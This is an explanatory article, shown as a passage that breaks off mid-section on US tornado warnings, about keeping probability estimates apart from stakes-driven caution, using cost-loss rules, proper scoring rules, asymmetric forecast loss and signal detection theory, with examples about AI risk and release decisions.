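# Separating probability estimates from stakes-driven caution in judgments of AI risk

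## What is the difference between how likely a catastrophe is and how cautiously to act?

A decision about a possible catastrophe involves two questions: how likely it is, and how much to spend, delay or give up to guard against it. A homeowner who buys fire insurance thinks a fire is unlikely, but she pays the premium because the house would cost so much to replace.

Arguments about artificial intelligence (AI) raise both questions at once. Researchers and commentators publish their personal probabilities that AI will cause human extinction or something about as bad, a number informally called p(doom). Companies and governments decide how long to test a system before its release. People can easily mistake a call for delay for a prediction of disaster, or take an estimate of 2% as a reason to be less careful. Simple arithmetic, most of it from weather forecasting, separates the two questions.

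A credence, or degree of belief, is how strongly someone believes something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* covers the norms for credences, including how they ought to change with the evidence. A person's credence in an event is the probability they actually assign to it, given what they know. Their reported probability is the number they state, which may be different. A loss is how bad an outcome would be for the person deciding, and a loss function assigns a loss to each possible error or outcome. The expected loss is the sum of each outcome's loss multiplied by its probability, so a 1% chance of losing $10,000 is an expected loss of $100. The decision threshold is the probability above which someone takes a precaution.

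### The cost-loss rule

Weather forecasters needed to link probability to action early on, because their customers must decide whether to grit the road, cover the fruit or load extra fuel. The meteorologist David Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces the standard model of this link to the early twentieth century and cites work by Anders Ångström from 1922.

Suppose a precaution costs C. Without it, the bad event brings a loss L; with it, no loss at all. Write p for the probability of the event. Someone who takes the precaution pays C whatever happens. Someone who skips it pays L if the event happens and nothing otherwise, which is an expected loss of p × L. The precaution is the cheaper choice when C is less than p × L, or in other words when

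p > C/L.

The ratio C/L is the decision threshold. The likelihood of the event appears nowhere in it, and 50% has no special standing.

The University of Utah's *Meteorology 5540*, a set of lecture notes, illustrates the ratio with rose bushes and frost. Suppose a gardener values her roses at $120 and the trouble of protecting them with a good cover at $6. Her threshold for covering them is a 6/120, or 5%, chance of frost. On a night with an 8% chance, the expected loss is $9.60, which is more than $6, so she covers them even though frost is unlikely.

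Few precautions work completely. If this one prevents only a fraction r of the loss, whoever takes it pays C and still faces an expected loss of (1 − r) × p × L. That total beats p × L only when C is less than r × p × L, so the rule becomes

p > C/(rL).

If the gardener has only an old bedsheet that would save half the roses, her threshold doubles to 10%, and an 8% chance of frost no longer justifies the trip outside. When r is small enough, the threshold exceeds 100%, and the precaution isn't worth taking even if disaster is certain. Huge stakes therefore don't justify a precaution that hardly works, unless it also takes very little money or effort.

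Thresholds for acting vary a good deal. Richardson lists cost-loss ratios from studies of real decisions: 0.03 for raisin drying, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for the fuel that aircraft carry, and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. A raisin grower should therefore act on a 5% chance of damaging weather, while a road crew should not act on a 5% chance of ice, even if both completely trust the same forecaster. In the Utah notes, the client estimates the losses and the forecaster's job is to provide accurate probabilities.

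Losses can include harms other than money. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, give the example of a governor who may have to evacuate a coastal city before a hurricane. The loss includes human suffering, and the rule works only if the governor can put a number on it. Many people would also rather pay a small cost every time than run a small risk of ruin, even when running the risk is better on average over the long run. Richardson accounts for this by replacing money with utility, a measure of how good or bad each outcome is for the person concerned. Risk-averse people then have thresholds below C/L, but their probability estimates stay the same.

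### One credence, two right decisions

Now take a company that has finished training an AI model and could release it on Monday or spend three more months testing it. A manager at the company and a government official have both studied the evidence. Each has a credence of 2% that the model has a flaw which, if it is released on Monday, will lead to a major cyberattack on hospitals. They agree that the delay would cost $50 million and that the extra tests would prevent half of the expected damage. They differ over what to count as damage. The manager counts lawsuits and lost customers. The official also counts the patients. (The figures are invented.)

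| | Manager | Official |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in the attack (p) | 2% | 2% |
| Cost of delay (C) | $50 million | $50 million |
| Loss if it happens (L) | $1 billion | $20 billion |
| Share of loss prevented (r) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Threshold, C/(rL) | 10% | 0.5% |
| Expected loss that delay prevents | $10 million | $200 million |
| Decision | Release | Delay |

Each of them has decided correctly given the losses they count. Whether a company may leave the patients out of its calculation is a serious legal and ethical question that testing can't answer. Both already agree that the risk is 2%, so arguing over that figure would not resolve their disagreement about which losses to count.

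The example also shows that better evidence should change the credence, while higher stakes should change only the threshold. If the first month of tests finds nothing and both credences fall to 0.2%, the official should favour release as well, since 0.2% is below the 0.5% threshold. If the official learns instead that an attack would reach twice as many patients, the loss doubles to $40 billion and the threshold halves to 0.25%. The credence stays at 2%, because the number of patients an attack would reach is not evidence about whether this model has the flaw.

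A real case of this confusion also involves 2%. In *Should GPT exist?*, a blog post of February 2023, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He wrote that his own might be as high as 0.02. That is a decision threshold. If refusing the bargain means losing the answers, accepting a risk of up to 0.02 means valuing them one-fiftieth as much as avoiding the catastrophe. About two weeks later, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson reported that some readers had taken the 0.02 for his estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, although he had never given such an estimate.

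Aaronson then did give a probability, also around 2%, that the race to build generative AI would play a central causal role in human extinction. In December 2023, in *On being wrong about AI*, he narrowed the claim to the classic scenario in which a machine destroys everyone in pursuit of some pointless goal, and added that he gave a much higher probability to catastrophes that involve AI in some way. (He also joked that he had got his 2% by taking the geometric mean of his most worried friends' 50% and everybody else's 0.1%.) His two numbers are about the same size, but they would change for different reasons. Losing interest in the deep questions should lower his Faust parameter without changing his credence. An early commenter on the February post correctly kept the two separate. He accepted 0.02 as Aaronson's limit, argued that the probability of doom could not reasonably be under 0.3,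 and concluded that Aaronson was being inconsistent.

### How to tell whether a probability is any good

A single probability estimate is hard to check. If someone gives rain a 20% chance and it rains, the 20% may still have been right. A long series of forecasts is easier to check, because forecasts are calibrated when events given a 20% chance happen 20% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) compared the company's forecasts with actual precipitation at 42 US locations over 14 months. Near-term forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated. But on the 4,930 occasions when the company gave a 20% chance for the same day, rain or snow followed only 5.5% of the time. A customer for whom precautions were worthwhile only above a 10% chance would have taken them on all of those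 occasions, even though precipitation was too rare to justify them.

Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. Precipitation fell on about 21% of the occasions in that study. This is the base rate, or how often a kind of event has happened in a chosen class of past cases. A forecaster who said 21% every morning would have been calibrated but would not have helped anyone choose between Tuesday and Wednesday. A good score also has to reward forecasters for telling wet days from dry ones.

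Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed a way to score probability forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He complained that forecasters could do better under the existing scoring systems by "hedging" or "playing the system" than by stating what they thought would happen. His score squares the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), then averages the squares over all the forecasts. Lower scores are better. Brier counted the gap for both rain and no rain, so his scale runs from 0 to 2; the usual version for a single event gives half his score. In his example of ten rain forecasts, with rain on three of the ten days, the forecaster scored 0.19. Forecasting a 30% chance of rain every day would have scored 0.42.

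Why does this stop people from playing the system? Let p be the forecaster's credence and q the number she reports. By her own lights, the penalty she should expect (on the usual scale) is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

= p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

She can't control the first term of the second line. The other term is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so she minimizes her expected penalty by reporting her credence. Suppose she believes 2% but says 20% to be safe. Her expected penalty rises from 0.0196 to 0.052, more than 2.5 times as high.

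A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by stating their credence. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call it strictly proper if every other report does worse, as is the case here. The theory took shape in the 1970s, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), with uses in meteorology, economics and psychology. The rule would not be proper if the penalty were the plain gap instead of its square. The expected penalty for a credence p and a report q would then be p + q(1 − 2p), so a forecaster with a credence of 2%, or any other credence below 50%, would do best by reporting zero.

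All of this assumes that the forecaster cares only about her score. If she will be blamed more for a missed storm than for a false alarm, her incentives are different, and what probability she should report is a separate question.

Leaving the stakes to her customers is also practical, because the forecaster rarely knows their thresholds. Palmer and Richardson credit the meteorologist Allan Murphy with showing in 1966 that a forecast's Brier score, measured as an improvement on the base rate, equals its average value to users whose cost-loss ratios are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Raising the number for one user makes it less useful to others. For example, the road crew has a threshold of 12.5%. If the forecaster believes 8% but reports 15% out of caution, the gritting trucks go out, and the crew spends $12.50 to prevent an expected $8 of damage for every $100 at stake. The crew had already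 allowed for the cost of accidents when it set its threshold, so the forecaster's caution counts that cost twice.

### Two ways to run the questions together

One confusion is to reason that because the stakes are enormous, a catastrophe must be likely, and so we must act. Enormous stakes don't make a catastrophe likely, but they do lower C/L, so a small credence may be enough to justify the precaution. This second argument is sound, and it often supports the same precaution as the first, which may be why people don't challenge the first. The inflated probability does harm when somebody else uses it. If the official in the release example told the manager 15% when the evidence supported 2%, the estimate would exceed a 10% threshold, and the manager would delay a release that should go ahead by the company's own reckoning.

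Stakes can sometimes be evidence about probability. Burglars prefer houses with more to steal, for example, so learning that a house contains valuables should raise the estimated chance of a burglary, as any other relevant evidence would. Some philosophers go further and doubt that anyone can keep probability estimates free of stakes at all.

The opposite mistake is to assume that because a catastrophe has never happened, it won't happen, and so no precaution is needed. A clean record should lower the credence, but how far depends on how many comparable chances the event has had to occur. Whether a low credence justifies doing nothing then depends on how it compares with C/(rL).

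The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2020), in *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction*, found this pattern in the early coverage of COVID-19. On 20 February 2020, a group of "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at prediction, gave only a 3% chance that there would be more than 200,000 cases a month later, which there were. Alexander largely excuses the forecasts but criticizes how people reasoned from low numbers, or from no numbers, as when they offered the reassurance that the United States had only ten cases. He argues that even a 10% or 20% chance of averting catastrophe would have justified quarantines and distancing. A writer for UnHerd made a similar point, noting that someone who is 90% sure no pandemic is coming still gives one a 10% chance, and that people refuse to play Russian roulette even though they would survive 83% of the time.

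Alexander's other example is a survey of a web forum on probabilistic reasoning. Frequent users, many of whom had paid to have their brains frozen after death, put the chance of revival at 12%. A comparison group with no interest in the procedure put it at 15%. Alexander supposes that this group saw a number under 50% and considered the matter no further. He may be right, but the survey as he describes it can't establish that, because people who care less about living again, or mind the fee more, need a higher chance of revival to justify signing up and can decline without making a mistake.

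Aaronson found a version of the error in his own thinking, where it distorted his probability estimate. In 2009 he had said that human-level AI might, for all he knew, be thousands of years away, and he thought of this as radical uncertainty. He later saw that he had placed the burden of proof only on people who expected dramatic change, and so had gone, without noticing, from not knowing to guessing that things would stay the same.

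The journalist Kelsey Piper treated the likelihood of a pandemic and the need to prepare for one as separate questions. On 6 February 2020 she wrote that the new virus probably would not become a nightmare pandemic, and she followed this with an article telling readers to stock up on food and supplies. Her advice was good even though her forecast leaned the wrong way. Alexander gives similar credit to the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who raised the alarm over Ebola in 2014 and later over COVID-19. Her Ebola warning quoted an official projection of a million cases, and about 30,000 followed. He does not count this as a failed prediction, because her point was that it might get that bad. That is a fair way to judge the precaution, but her credence is impossible to check because she attached no probability to the warning. If she had given many such warnings a 10% chance, about one in ten should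 have come true.

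## What number should a forecaster give when one error costs more than the other?

In the cost-loss rule, the forecaster states a probability and her customers supply the stakes. Often, though, people want a point forecast, which is a single number that stands in for a full probability distribution, such as the year in which an AI system will first be able to do a certain job. Her distribution over possible years should depend only on her evidence, but the best single year to give also depends on which errors would do the most harm.

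Suppose a health agency wants safety rules in place before AI systems can design and run biology experiments without human help. Its forecaster has these credences about when that will happen. (They are invented, and she considers only six dates to keep the arithmetic short.)

| Year of arrival | Credence | Chance of arrival by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2029 | 20% | 30% |
| 2031 | 25% | 55% |
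| 2034 | 20% | 75% |
| 2040 | 15% | 90% |
| 2055 | 10% | 100% |

### Three loss functions

Gneiting (2011), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, lists the error measures in common use, starting with the squared error. Write Y for the year of arrival, m for its mean and x for the forecast. The expected squared error is then

(variance of Y) + (x − m)².

The forecaster can't change the variance, so her best forecast is the mean, which here falls between 2034 and 2035. The mean is sensitive to remote possibilities. If she moved her last 10% of probability from 2055 to 2105, the mean would become five years later, even though her credences about the next two decades would be unchanged.

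The agency has no reason to care about squared errors. Rules that are ready too early burden researchers for nothing, while rules that are late let the experiments go ahead without them. Suppose each year of lateness does four times as much harm as each year of earliness. This is an example of a lin-lin (linear-linear) loss, which rises in a straight line with the size of the error in either direction, but more steeply in one direction than the other.

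The agency can find the best date by considering postponing its deadline a little at a time. Each year of postponement reduces the loss by 1 unit if the capability has not arrived yet and increases it by 4 units if it has. If F is the chance that it has arrived by the current deadline, postponing lowers the expected loss as long as 1 − F is greater than 4F, which means F is below 1/5. The agency should therefore plan for the 20th percentile, the date by which the chance of arrival reaches 20%. More generally, if being late is k times as bad as being early, the best percentile is 1/(1 + k), which is the median when k = 1.

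In the table, the chance of arrival passes 20% in 2029. Planning for 2029 has an expected loss of 6.55 units, compared with 7.55 for 2031, the median date, and 12.8 for 2034, the listed date closest to the mean.

Suppose a company would be ruined if it built a product around the capability too early. For this company, building too early is four times as bad as building too late, so it should plan for the 80th percentile, which is 2040. The agency and the company could have the same credences even if a newspaper reports that the government expects the capability in 2029 and industry expects it in 2040. The agency would give a 70% chance that the capability arrives after 2029.

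Some losses grow faster than a straight line. If a flood wall is half a metre too low, the town gets wet, and if it is two metres too low, people may drown. Linex loss is roughly linear in one direction and exponential in the other. Let e be the outcome minus the forecast and let a be a positive number. The loss is then

exp(ae) − ae − 1,

up to a constant factor. Setting the slope of the expected loss to zero gives exp(ax) = E[exp(aY)], where E stands for the expected value. If Y has a normal distribution with mean m and variance s², the right-hand side is exp(am + a²s²/2), so the best forecast is

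x = m + as²/2.

Suppose, for example, that the town expects the river to crest at 3 metres, with a standard deviation of half a metre, and that a = 2. It should plan for 3.25 metres. If the standard deviation were a full metre, it should plan for 4 metres, even though the expected crest is still 3. Doubling the standard deviation quadruples the safety margin, whereas under lin-lin loss it would only double it. If the distribution has a long enough upper tail, the expected linex loss is infinite whatever the town plans for, so there is no best number.

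The lin-lin result was in decision theory textbooks by the 1960s. In 1969 the economist Clive Granger proved when these complications don't matter. In Gneiting's restatement of one of his theorems, if the loss is the same in both directions and the distribution is symmetric with a single peak, the best forecast is the mean, which is also the median and the most likely value. When the loss is asymmetric, the best forecast is the mean plus a deliberate bias. Economists usually credit this result to Granger, Arnold Zellner (1986), and Peter Christoffersen and Francis Diebold (1997). Iacopini, Ravazzolo and Rossini (2020), in *Proper scoring rules for evaluating asymmetry in density forecasting*, note that Christoffersen and Diebold studied both lin-lin and linex loss.

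### When the event either happens or does not

For a yes-or-no event, the forecaster reports a probability q. Under the Brier score, her best report is her credence p. Suppose instead that her employer counts underestimates w times as heavily as overestimates. If the event happens, any report below 100% was an underestimate, and she pays w(1 − q)². If it does not happen, she pays q². Her expected penalty is

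wp(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q².

The slope is zero when wp(1 − q) = (1 − p)q, so her best report is

q = wp/(wp + 1 − p).

This is easier to read in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not:

q/(1 − q) = w × p/(1 − p).

The weighting multiplies her odds by w. If her credence is 5%, her odds are 1 to 19, so with w = 10 her best report has odds of 10 to 19, or about 34%.

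| Credence | Best report, w = 3 | Best report, w = 10 | Best report, w = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 9% | 50% |
| 5% | 14% | 34% | 84% |
| 20% | 43% | 71% | 96% |
| 50% | 75% | 91% | 99% |

The formula is a special case of a theorem by Gneiting about scores that weight some outcomes more than others. To find the best report under such a score, the forecaster multiplies each outcome's probability by its weight, rescales the results to add up to 100%, and gives the report that would be best for those new probabilities under the original, unweighted score.

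Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, has the same form. If the forecaster found evidence ten times as likely to appear when a catastrophe is coming as when it is not, her credence should also go from 5% to 34%. So a reader who sees only the 34% cannot tell whether she has found new evidence or is just afraid of being blamed. Some psychologists think people make a similar adjustment without noticing.

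Anyone who knows w can reverse it:

p = q/(q + w(1 − q)).

With w = 10, a reader who knows w can convert a report of 34% back to the forecaster's estimate of 5%. A reader who wrongly guesses that w is 3 gets 15%, and one who takes the report at face value believes 34%.

An employer can care more about one kind of error without distorting the report. As Iacopini and colleagues explain, Robert Winkler showed in 1994 how to make a scoring rule asymmetric while keeping it proper. The weighted score described earlier rewards exaggeration because its scale depends on what happens, whereas the scale of Winkler's scores depends on whether the report is above or below a chosen level.

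### Did the Federal Reserve fear inflation?

Economists have looked for signs of asymmetric loss in official forecasts. Before each meeting of the committee that sets US interest rates, Federal Reserve staff prepare forecasts known as the Green Book. Capistrán (2008), in *Bias in Federal Reserve inflation forecasts*, studied the Green Book's inflation forecasts from late 1968 to mid-1998. They tended to be too low until Paul Volcker became Fed chairman in August 1979, and too high afterwards.

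*Bias in Federal Reserve Inflation Forecasts* (Capistrán Carmona, 2005), the working version of the paper, puts the later bias at about half a percentage point, so when the staff forecast 3%, inflation averaged about 2.5%. Christina and David Romer had earlier found no bias in the Fed's forecasts, but their data ended in 1991, and over that period the forecasts that were too low roughly cancelled out those that were too high.

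By the usual standard, the Fed's staff were irrational, because they could have improved their forecasts after 1979 by subtracting half a point. They also seemed to miss information that others had, since the best combination for current-quarter inflation after 1979 was a plain average of the Fed's forecast and the typical forecast from a survey of private forecasters.

Capistrán argues that the Fed came to fear high inflation more than low inflation. In his model, a central bank sets interest rates so that its inflation forecast equals its target. If overshooting the target is worse than undershooting it, the bank aims for expected inflation slightly below the target, so its forecast is higher than the inflation it expects.

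Capistrán estimated how much more the Fed feared high inflation using a method from Elliott, Timmermann and Komunjer (2005), *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss*. Earlier researchers had mostly assumed a loss function and tested whether the forecasts were rational. With this method, researchers instead search a family of loss functions for the one that would make the forecasts rational. In the version Capistrán used, the squared error is weighted by α when the forecast was too low and by 1 − α when it was too high, so α = 0.5 means symmetric loss. A rational forecaster's errors, weighted this way, should average zero, and nothing she knew at the time should predict them. The researcher finds the α that comes closest to meeting these conditions, then tests whether the remaining misfit is too large to be chance.

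Capistrán Carmona estimated that the Fed treated underpredicting inflation as four times as bad as overpredicting it by the same amount from Volcker's appointment onwards, but only a third as bad before then. With those weights, the test did not reject rationality in either period. The size of the bias is also plausible. If the errors are normally distributed, a four-to-one weighting of squared errors puts the best forecast about 0.55 standard deviations above the mean, so a bias of half a point would fit staff whose uncertainty had a standard deviation of roughly 0.9 points.

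This explanation fits Volcker's reputation as an enemy of inflation. But 1979 and 1980 also brought an oil shock and crop failures, and forecasters who were slow to see inflation rising, and then slow to see it falling, would have made similar errors. Capistrán argues that slow learning does not easily explain why the bias lasted so long and changed sign. He also cites Alan Blinder, a former vice-chairman of the Fed, who recalled that central banks face more political criticism for acting early against inflation than for acting early against unemployment. But this asymmetry doesn't seem to explain the high inflation forecasts after 1979, because a bank that feared such criticism would want its forecasts to be low.

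Evidence from other official and professional forecasts is mixed. Chatagny and Siliverstovs (2013) applied the method to tax revenue forecasts by the 26 Swiss cantons between 1944 and 2010 and found asymmetric loss in most cantons. *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality with Many Moments* (Lee and Wang, 2025) used a US survey of professional forecasters and found nearly symmetric loss for economic output and prices. For consumption and investment, the forecasters appeared to treat overestimates as worse than underestimates.

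### Why a biased record cannot tell caution from error

Two forecasters might both say that inflation will be 3.5% when the evidence supports 3%, one because they misread the evidence and the other because they believe 3% but add half a point to be safe. If both continue this way for thirty years, their records will be identical.

If the tests use only the average error, any steady bias can pass for caution, because they have one condition to meet and one number, α, to adjust. Some α therefore fits exactly, which leaves nothing to test. Tests that assume symmetric loss can easily make the opposite mistake and treat caution as irrationality. Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005), in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, showed that even a slight asymmetry in the loss function can mislead the standard tests of rationality. They calculated how much asymmetry would produce the same test results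 as a given amount of inefficiency. When they allowed for asymmetric loss in survey forecasts of US output growth, they concluded that assuming symmetry might account for much of the irrationality that earlier tests had found.

Knowing what information the forecaster had helps somewhat. If her errors this quarter are predictable from the unemployment figures she had last quarter, a fixed preference for high forecasts does not explain them. But an outsider has to guess which figures she used. Lee and Wang point out that six candidate pieces of information can be combined in 63 ways, and that the estimate of α is highly sensitive to the choice. Even if a test clearly rejects rationality, the forecaster may be rational with a loss function outside the family the researcher tried. Patton and Timmermann showed that researchers can assume less about the loss function if they assume more about how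 the economy behaves, which helps only if they know more about the economy than about the loss function.

Schmidt, Katzfuss and Gneiting (2019), in *Interpretation of point forecasts with unknown directive*, argue that nobody can recover the loss function from forecasts and outcomes alone, because many loss functions have the same best forecast. The mean, for example, is best under squared error and under a class of other loss functions, some of them asymmetric. Schmidt et al. recommend estimating which feature of the distribution the forecasts match, without trying to explain why they match it.

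One study tested whether the Fed's forecasts of economic growth from 1969 to 2012 matched a constant percentile of the range of outcomes its staff considered possible. The forecasts made late in the preceding quarter fitted a constant 59th percentile, with a standard error of 4 points, so they leaned slightly high. No constant percentile fitted the forecasts made in the middle of that quarter very well, and those leaned higher when the staff expected strong growth.

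Schmidt and his colleagues found a similar pattern in a European weather centre's rainfall forecasts for London, which tended to be too high ahead of extreme rain. Those forecasts come from a computer simulation of the atmosphere, which has no motive to be cautious, although the experts who tune it may have built in some of their own preferences. A record that looks cautious is therefore weak evidence that anyone was cautious on purpose.

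### Naming the quantity in advance

Some of this confusion arises because people ask forecasters for their "best prediction" without saying what "best" means, a complaint Gneiting quotes from Joseph Engelberg, Charles Manski and Jared Williams. Some forecasters give a mean and others a median, while those for whom errors in one direction are worse may give some other percentile. After they have answered, someone chooses a measure and grades them all by it.

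Gneiting shows how serious this problem can be by simulating a volatile asset price. A "statistician" knows the process that generates the price and always forecasts its true mean. An "optimist" forecasts 5 every day, and a "pessimist" forecasts 0.05. Over 100,000 forecasts, the statistician easily has the lowest squared error. But the pessimist has a slightly lower absolute error than the statistician, 0.96 against 0.97, and by far the lowest percentage error. The optimist has the lowest error when it is measured as a share of the forecast instead of the outcome.

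Percentage error is popular in business. In three surveys published between 1995 and 2007, between 44% and 52% of respondents said they used it. The measure favours low forecasts, because a forecast that is too low can miss by at most 100%, while one that is too high can miss by thousands of per cent. In the simulation, a forecaster who knew she would be graded this way should have forecast a number close to zero every day.

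Gneiting recommends telling the forecaster in advance either the exact score the evaluator will use, so that she can work out the best forecast for it, or the quantity wanted, such as the mean or the 20th percentile. In the second case, the evaluator has to use a score under which that quantity is the best answer. The health agency could ask for the date by which she thinks the capability has a 20% chance of arriving. If it asks only when the capability will arrive, she has to guess at the agency's losses, and the company may mistake her answer for a median.

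Some quantities cannot be requested and scored in this way. Banks often measure risk by the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases, and anyone interested in the worst outcomes of AI might well want the same kind of average. But Gneiting proves that no score makes this average the best answer in general, so an evaluator has no sound way to compare forecasts of it alone.

He would prefer forecasters to give the whole distribution where they can, though the choice of score still makes some difference even then. Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, compared a normal forecast with twice the true variance and one with half the true variance. Of two widely used proper scores, the logarithmic score gives the better rating to the wide forecast and the continuous ranked probability score to the narrow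 one. A forecaster who thinks conditions may have changed since she collected her data can use such differences to hedge.

The question "When will it arrive?" has several defensible answers, so the agency's forecaster may answer 2029 in good faith, as long as she says that it is a 20th percentile. But "How likely is it?" is a request for her probability. If she has a credence of 5% in a catastrophe and answers 34%, she has given the wrong number, however good her reasons for worrying about an underestimate.

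## How is the threshold for an alarm different from the quality of the evidence?

Many warnings come without a probability. A smoke detector sounds or stays silent, and a forecaster issues a tornado warning or doesn't. If most of the alarms are false, the evidence behind them may be poor, or it may be good and the people in charge may have chosen to sound the alarm at slight signs of danger because a miss would do so much harm. Signal detection theory has separate measures for the quality of the evidence and the threshold for an alarm.

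### Hits, misses and false alarms

*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates the theory with glaucoma, an eye disease that usually goes with high pressure in the eye. In its made-up figures, the pressure ranges from 0 to 40 units in healthy eyes and from 10 to 50 in diseased ones. A reading of 45 can only come from a diseased eye, but a reading of 25 could come from either kind. The doctor has to choose a cutoff, or criterion, and act on every reading above it.

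If the eye is diseased, a reading above the criterion is a hit and one below it is a miss. If the eye is healthy, a reading above the criterion is a false alarm and one below it is a correct rejection. The hit rate is the share of real dangers that set off the alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that do. Lowering the criterion raises both rates.

Swets and his colleagues also give an example from breast cancer screening. A radiologist who orders more tests whenever the chance of cancer is above 5% might catch 80% of cancers and alarm 20% of women without it. If she becomes more cautious and acts at 2% instead, she might catch 95% of cancers and alarm 50% of the healthy women, even though she is no better at reading mammograms.

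The answer depends on discrimination, which is how well the evidence tells real dangers from harmless cases. If the evidence has a normal distribution in both groups, with the same spread, the usual measure is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. When d′ is zero, the evidence is worthless. Anyone who knows the two rates can calculate it:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

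where z(h) is the point on a standard normal distribution that has a share h of the distribution below it. For the radiologist, d′ is 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68 with the first threshold and 1.64 − 0 = 1.64 with the second. She reads the mammograms about equally well in both cases and has only become more cautious.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible criterion. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) traces the graph to radar research after the Second World War. The curve runs from the bottom left corner, where the alarm never sounds, to the top right, where it always does. Changing the criterion moves the system along its curve. Better evidence bends the curve towards the top left corner, where every danger sets off the alarm and nothing else does. The area under the curve is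 the chance that a randomly chosen danger produces stronger evidence than a randomly chosen harmless case. This chance is 50% when the evidence is no better than a coin toss and 92% when d′ is 2.

### Where to set the criterion

Write b for the base rate of the danger, M for the cost of a miss and A for the cost of a false alarm. Suppose some evidence x comes in, and let f₁(x) and f₀(x) be how often dangerous and harmless cases produce it. The expected cost of silence is then proportional to b × f₁(x) × M, and the expected cost of an alarm to (1 − b) × f₀(x) × A. The alarm should sound when silence would cost more, which is when

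f₁(x)/f₀(x) > (1 − b)/b × A/M.

The left-hand side is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as common this evidence is in dangerous cases as in harmless ones. The right-hand side is the odds against the danger multiplied by the ratio of the cost of a false alarm to the cost of a miss. *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values* (Kaivanto and Steel, 2019) gives the same condition and explains that both costs are differences. The cost of a miss, M, is how much worse a miss is than a hit, so M is small for a disease with no treatment, however terrible the disease is.

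The threshold can also be a probability. In *The Relationship Between ROC, Performance, and the Quality-Decision Threshold Diagrams* (2020), the meteorologist Harold Brooks puts it at A/(A + M), where A is the cost of a false alarm and M is how much more a miss costs than a hit. If a precaution costs C and prevents a loss of L, then A is C and M is L − C, so the formula reduces to C/L, the cost-loss rule.

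The base rate appears in the first version of the threshold but not in the second, because a person's credence after seeing the evidence already takes the base rate into account, whereas a pressure reading does not. Kaivanto and Steel illustrate how much this can matter with a test for tuberculosis that has a d′ of 1, assuming that a miss is 400 times as bad as a false alarm. In the United States, where the base rate is 0.05%, the best criterion detects only about 14% of cases and gives false alarms for about 2% of healthy people. In Zambia's Lusaka province, where the base rate is 0.87%, it detects 96% of cases and gives false alarms for 78% of healthy people. Doctors in both places should act at the same probability of disease, but an American doctor needs a much stronger test result to reach it.

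### An alarm that is usually false

Suppose that 1% of cases are dangerous, a miss is 500 times as bad as a false alarm, and d′ is 2. The alarm should sound when the likelihood ratio is above 99 × 1/500, or 0.198. So it should sound even when the evidence is five times as common in harmless cases as in dangerous ones.

If the evidence averages 0 in harmless cases and d′ in dangerous ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both, the likelihood ratio at x is exp(d′x − d′²/2). Setting it equal to 0.198 gives

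x = d′/2 + ln(0.198)/d′ = 1 − 0.81 = 0.19.

With this criterion, the system catches about 96% of real dangers and sounds in about 42% of harmless cases, which is its false-alarm rate. Out of 10,000 cases, 100 are dangerous, and the system catches about 96 of those but also sounds in about 4,200 harmless ones. About 98% of its alarms are therefore false. This percentage is the false-alarm ratio, which people often confuse with the false-alarm rate.

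A manager might look at the 98% and demand a higher criterion. The next table gives the results, with the loss from one false alarm as the unit.

| Criterion | Dangers caught | Harmless cases with an alarm | Alarms that are false | Cost per 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 (best) | 96% | 42% | 98% | 6,000 |
| 1 | 84% | 16% | 95% | 9,500 |
| 2 | 50% | 2% | 82% | 25,200 |
| 2.9 | 18% | 0.2% | 50% | 40,800 |

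The evidence is equally good in every row, but if the manager requires half of the alarms to be real, the system will miss 82 of the 100 dangers and the total cost will be almost seven times as high.

The false-alarm ratio is also a poor guide to how good the evidence is. In the next table, each system uses the best criterion for its own d′, with the same base rate and costs as before.

| d′ | Dangers caught | Harmless cases with an alarm | Alarms that are false | Cost per 10,000 cases |
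|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 9,900 |
| 1 | 98% | 87% | 99% | 9,400 |
| 2 | 96% | 42% | 98% | 6,000 |
| 3 | 98% | 17% | 94% | 2,700 |

With worthless evidence, the best policy is to sound the alarm every time, and 99% of the alarms are false. With very good evidence, 94% of alarms are still false, although the total loss from false alarms and missed dangers is almost three quarters lower. Many false alarms do not by themselves show bad forecasting, because even a highly skilled forecaster can produce them when the danger is rare and severe. Judging the forecaster also requires the hit rate and the number of harmless cases in which no alarm sounded.

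Both tables use a fixed value for the harm from a false alarm. If a false alarm makes people respond less to later warnings, A should include that harm too, which raises the best criterion.

### What happened to US tornado warnings in 2012?

The US National Weather Service's record of tornado warnings is long enough to try this on a real system. *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Brooks and Correia, 2018) covers 1986 to 2016. The share of tornadoes that had a warning before they formed rose from about 25% to about 70%, then fell to about 50% after 2012. For tornadoes warned in advance, the mean lead time was 18.8 minutes up to 2011 and 15.6 minutes from 2012.

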